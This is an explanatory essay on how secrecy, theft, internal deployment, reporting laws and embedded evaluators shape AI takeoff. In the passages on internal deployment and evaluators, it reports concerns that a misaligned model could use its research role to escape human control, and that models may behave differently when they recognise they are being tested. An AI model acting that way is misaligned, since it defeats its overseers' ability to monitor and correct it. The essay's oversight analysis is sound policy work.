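Governments have forced delays too. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 made OpenAI delay the model's full release. Such restrictions can cost a company revenue without stopping it from using the models in its own research, so they may do little to slow the feedback loop.

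OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a company will stop for days or weeks after a visible failure, but weaker evidence that it would give up a lead because of a danger that hadn't yet appeared. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that companies should document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and company president Greg Brockman also support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

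Anthropic's waiting period is a better test, because it restricts the use of new models even when nothing has gone wrong. The company's chief executive thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days in the absence of a rule that also applies to its competitors.

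## How secrecy shapes the final stretch

Outsiders learn about the pace of AI research mostly from what companies choose to publish, so secrecy can hide a takeoff. It can also make one faster or slower. A company can hide its progress without slowing down by using a new model for months before releasing it. If it stops publishing its methods, it slows its rivals, even if it releases every model immediately.

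### Ideas that stop moving between companies

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Leading companies now keep most of their training methods secret, so each has to rediscover what the others already know, including which ideas failed. In Burtsev's simulations, three organisations that kept their advances secret took more than twice as long to reach superintelligence as three that shared them.

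Secrets don't last as long in reality as they do in simulations. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method. Knowing that something works helps a rival decide where to look, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months.

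Secrecy probably slows the leader less than its rivals, especially once AI does most of the research. Suppose a leading company gets 80 useful ideas a year from its own staff and 20 from other companies. Losing the outside ideas would cut its supply by a fifth. If AI makes the company's own research five times as productive while its rivals stay at the old pace, it has 400 ideas of its own, and losing the other 20 would cut its supply by less than 5%.

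During the final stretch, secrecy would mainly slow the followers and lengthen the leader's lead. The leader could use the extra time for safety work or to get further ahead. Hiding progress might also make a race less intense, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it would make it harder to verify an agreement to slow down.

### Dividing knowledge inside a project

A project that wants to keep secrets from its rivals usually has to keep some of them from its own staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what their jobs required. He wrote in his memoirs that this made the work more efficient, because people kept to their own tasks. Many of the scientists disagreed. The physicist Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos in 1943 after about six weeks, partly over this policy. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held weekly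 meetings where its scientists could discuss the whole problem.

The physicist Richard Feynman supervised young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, nine times as fast. These figures are one man's recollection of one team, and the team also changed how it organised the calculations. How much secrecy delayed the whole project is a matter of opinion, because nobody can rerun it without the secrecy.

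An AI company that divided up knowledge in this way could lose even more. Trammell expects automated researchers to have an advantage over people because they can share code and experiment logs, and strict secrecy between teams of agents would reduce that advantage. But automation would also make secrecy easier. Copies of a model don't leave to work for a competitor, and a company that needs fewer human researchers can share its methods with fewer people.

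### Theft of methods and models

Someone who steals a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, can run the model almost immediately. If they steal only the training method, they still have to train a model, which takes months and a great many chips.

Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that if companies train a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the method and may be able to steal the weights. The method is easier to steal partly because it is smaller. If the weights take up two terabytes and a spy can send out one megabyte a second unnoticed, copying the weights would take 23 days, while copying a ten-megabyte description of the training method would take ten seconds. A recruited employee could also remember much of the method.

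Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that American companies shouldn't push ahead until they can keep out government hackers. In July, a security startup called Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. Taking over accounts is easier than secretly copying a frontier model, but a state would have far more time and skill than a startup. Harjas worries most that a theft would erase the American lead just when companies wanted to use it to work on safety.

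Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA have warned about companies based in China using this method, called distillation. It works only if the company can use the original model, so keeping a model internal would prevent it.

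The best reason to doubt that theft would erase a lead for long is that the thief also needs chips. A thief with the leader's model but only a tenth of the leader's chips can run a tenth as many AI researchers. In Jones's equation, with λ at 0.6, its software would improve about a quarter as fast as the leader's. The thief would catch up on the day of the theft, then fall behind again unless it could keep stealing.

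The Soviet atomic bomb is a useful comparison. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, so spying saved it two or three years. The work still took four years, largely because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors and plants. A country that stole AI secrets and already had data centres wouldn't have to wait as long, though it couldn't quickly make up a large shortage of chips.

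Fear of theft can also change the leader's speed. A company might slow down to improve security if it still hopes to protect its lead, but it has less reason to stop for safety tests if it thinks it has already lost that lead.

### Models that only the company uses

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, predicted in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced AI would exist first, and perhaps only, inside companies. A company can use such a model to automate the work of researchers, its scarcest resource, without showing the results to competitors or regulators. Apollo was most worried that a misaligned model might use its research role to escape human control, or that a small group might gain enormous power before anyone noticed.

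Companies had a strong reason not to hide their best models at the time, because their value depended on investors believing that they had the best technology. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from the same year, reports that most of the researchers interviewed thought internal models were only one release ahead of public ones. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, said of unreleased models, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson thought the incentive to release could change once internal AI was responsible for most research progress, because a company would then gain more from keeping the model to itself.

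Even an ordinary delay before release hides more progress as the pace of progress rises. Suppose a company always releases improvements four months after it starts using them, and its pace rises from 1 to 5 times the old rate over sixteen months. The table measures capability in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months since the acceleration began | Actual pace over the last four months | Level inside the company | Public level | Hidden gap | Pace that outsiders see |
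|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 | 5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 5 |

The public sees each advance four months late throughout, but the hidden gap grows from four months of progress at the old pace to twenty. Outsiders see no acceleration during the first four months, although the pace has doubled. If superintelligence arrives six months after the superhuman AI researcher, the public first sees the researcher two months before superintelligence arrives.

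The public picture is much more misleading when a company stops releasing models. Suppose it releases nothing new after month 8 until its best model comes out in month 16. The public level stays at 12 for eight months, then jumps to 60 in a day. Outsiders would think progress had stalled and then leapt forward by four years, while the company's researchers had seen a fast but steady climb.

We already have some evidence of a gap like this. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. METR's own team hadn't foreseen a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that companies can give a model about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary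 users can. A company could therefore get more from a model than the public could, even if it released the model immediately.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few laws that mention internal use directly. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of such risks, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

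SB 53 doesn't require companies to report how much of their research AI does or how fast their models are improving. Its summaries are also three months apart. If a takeoff made progress five times faster, a company would make fifteen months of progress at the old pace between one summary and the next.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models apply mainly when a company puts a model on the European market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 calculations in training. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also give the Commission a report on each of their most capable models before release, which covers how they use the model to develop other models. But a model that never reaches the market may not need one. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model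 goes on sale, and lawyers disagree about how much the exemption covers.

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which figures to report. They suggest requiring companies to report the share of research contributions made by AI and the rate at which algorithms are getting more efficient. Companies could also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Economists need these figures to improve their estimates of r, and the figures would also help settle how much a shortage of experiment compute slows research.

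The proposed reports would also cover accidents with internal models and how a company decides to use a model more widely. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules only to companies with the most capable AI. They warn that a badly designed power to restrict research could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the past, outside testers usually examined a model just before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is too late, because an AI can cause harm while its developer is still working on it. A car's crash test can wait until the car is ready for sale because the car mainly endangers its users. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the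 Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and many risks depend on how a company monitors its models.

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

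For its November assessment of Anthropic's pace, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR used that right to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they were meant to protect.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, both in training and in internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment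 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Apollo can at least explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work.

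Neither Apollo's project nor Transluce's measures how fast OpenAI's research is accelerating, so either could find a dangerous model without revealing that a takeoff had begun. Measuring the pace also takes time. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, and a company moving five times faster than before would make more than a year of progress at the old pace in those weeks. Evaluators who stay permanently and already know the data could work faster. Chan and colleagues cite the government inspectors who supervise American nuclear plants and banks as precedents. Those inspectors have legal powers, whereas AI companies invite their evaluators and set most of the terms.

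### The cost of openness

In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White called the material commercially sensitive and repeated that it could help other developers go faster, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

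Anthropic's argument is strong for training methods. If a company published a technique that doubled software efficiency, its competitors could adopt it within months, which would speed up the whole field and leave the leader less room for caution. The argument is weaker for measurements of the results, because a rival can't train a better model just by knowing that AI does a quarter of Anthropic's research. Results can still help competitors, as OpenAI's first reasoning model did by showing them that the approach worked, and news of a fast pace can make them hurry.

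A company can reduce these drawbacks by giving sensitive information only to people who will keep it confidential. California already receives risk summaries this way. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, but a government that knows nothing about a takeoff can't respond to it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to use its power to demand METR's full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed.

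Companies can also publish some measures of progress without explaining how they achieved it. After OpenAI announced its pilot, it released figures on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) over time. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign.
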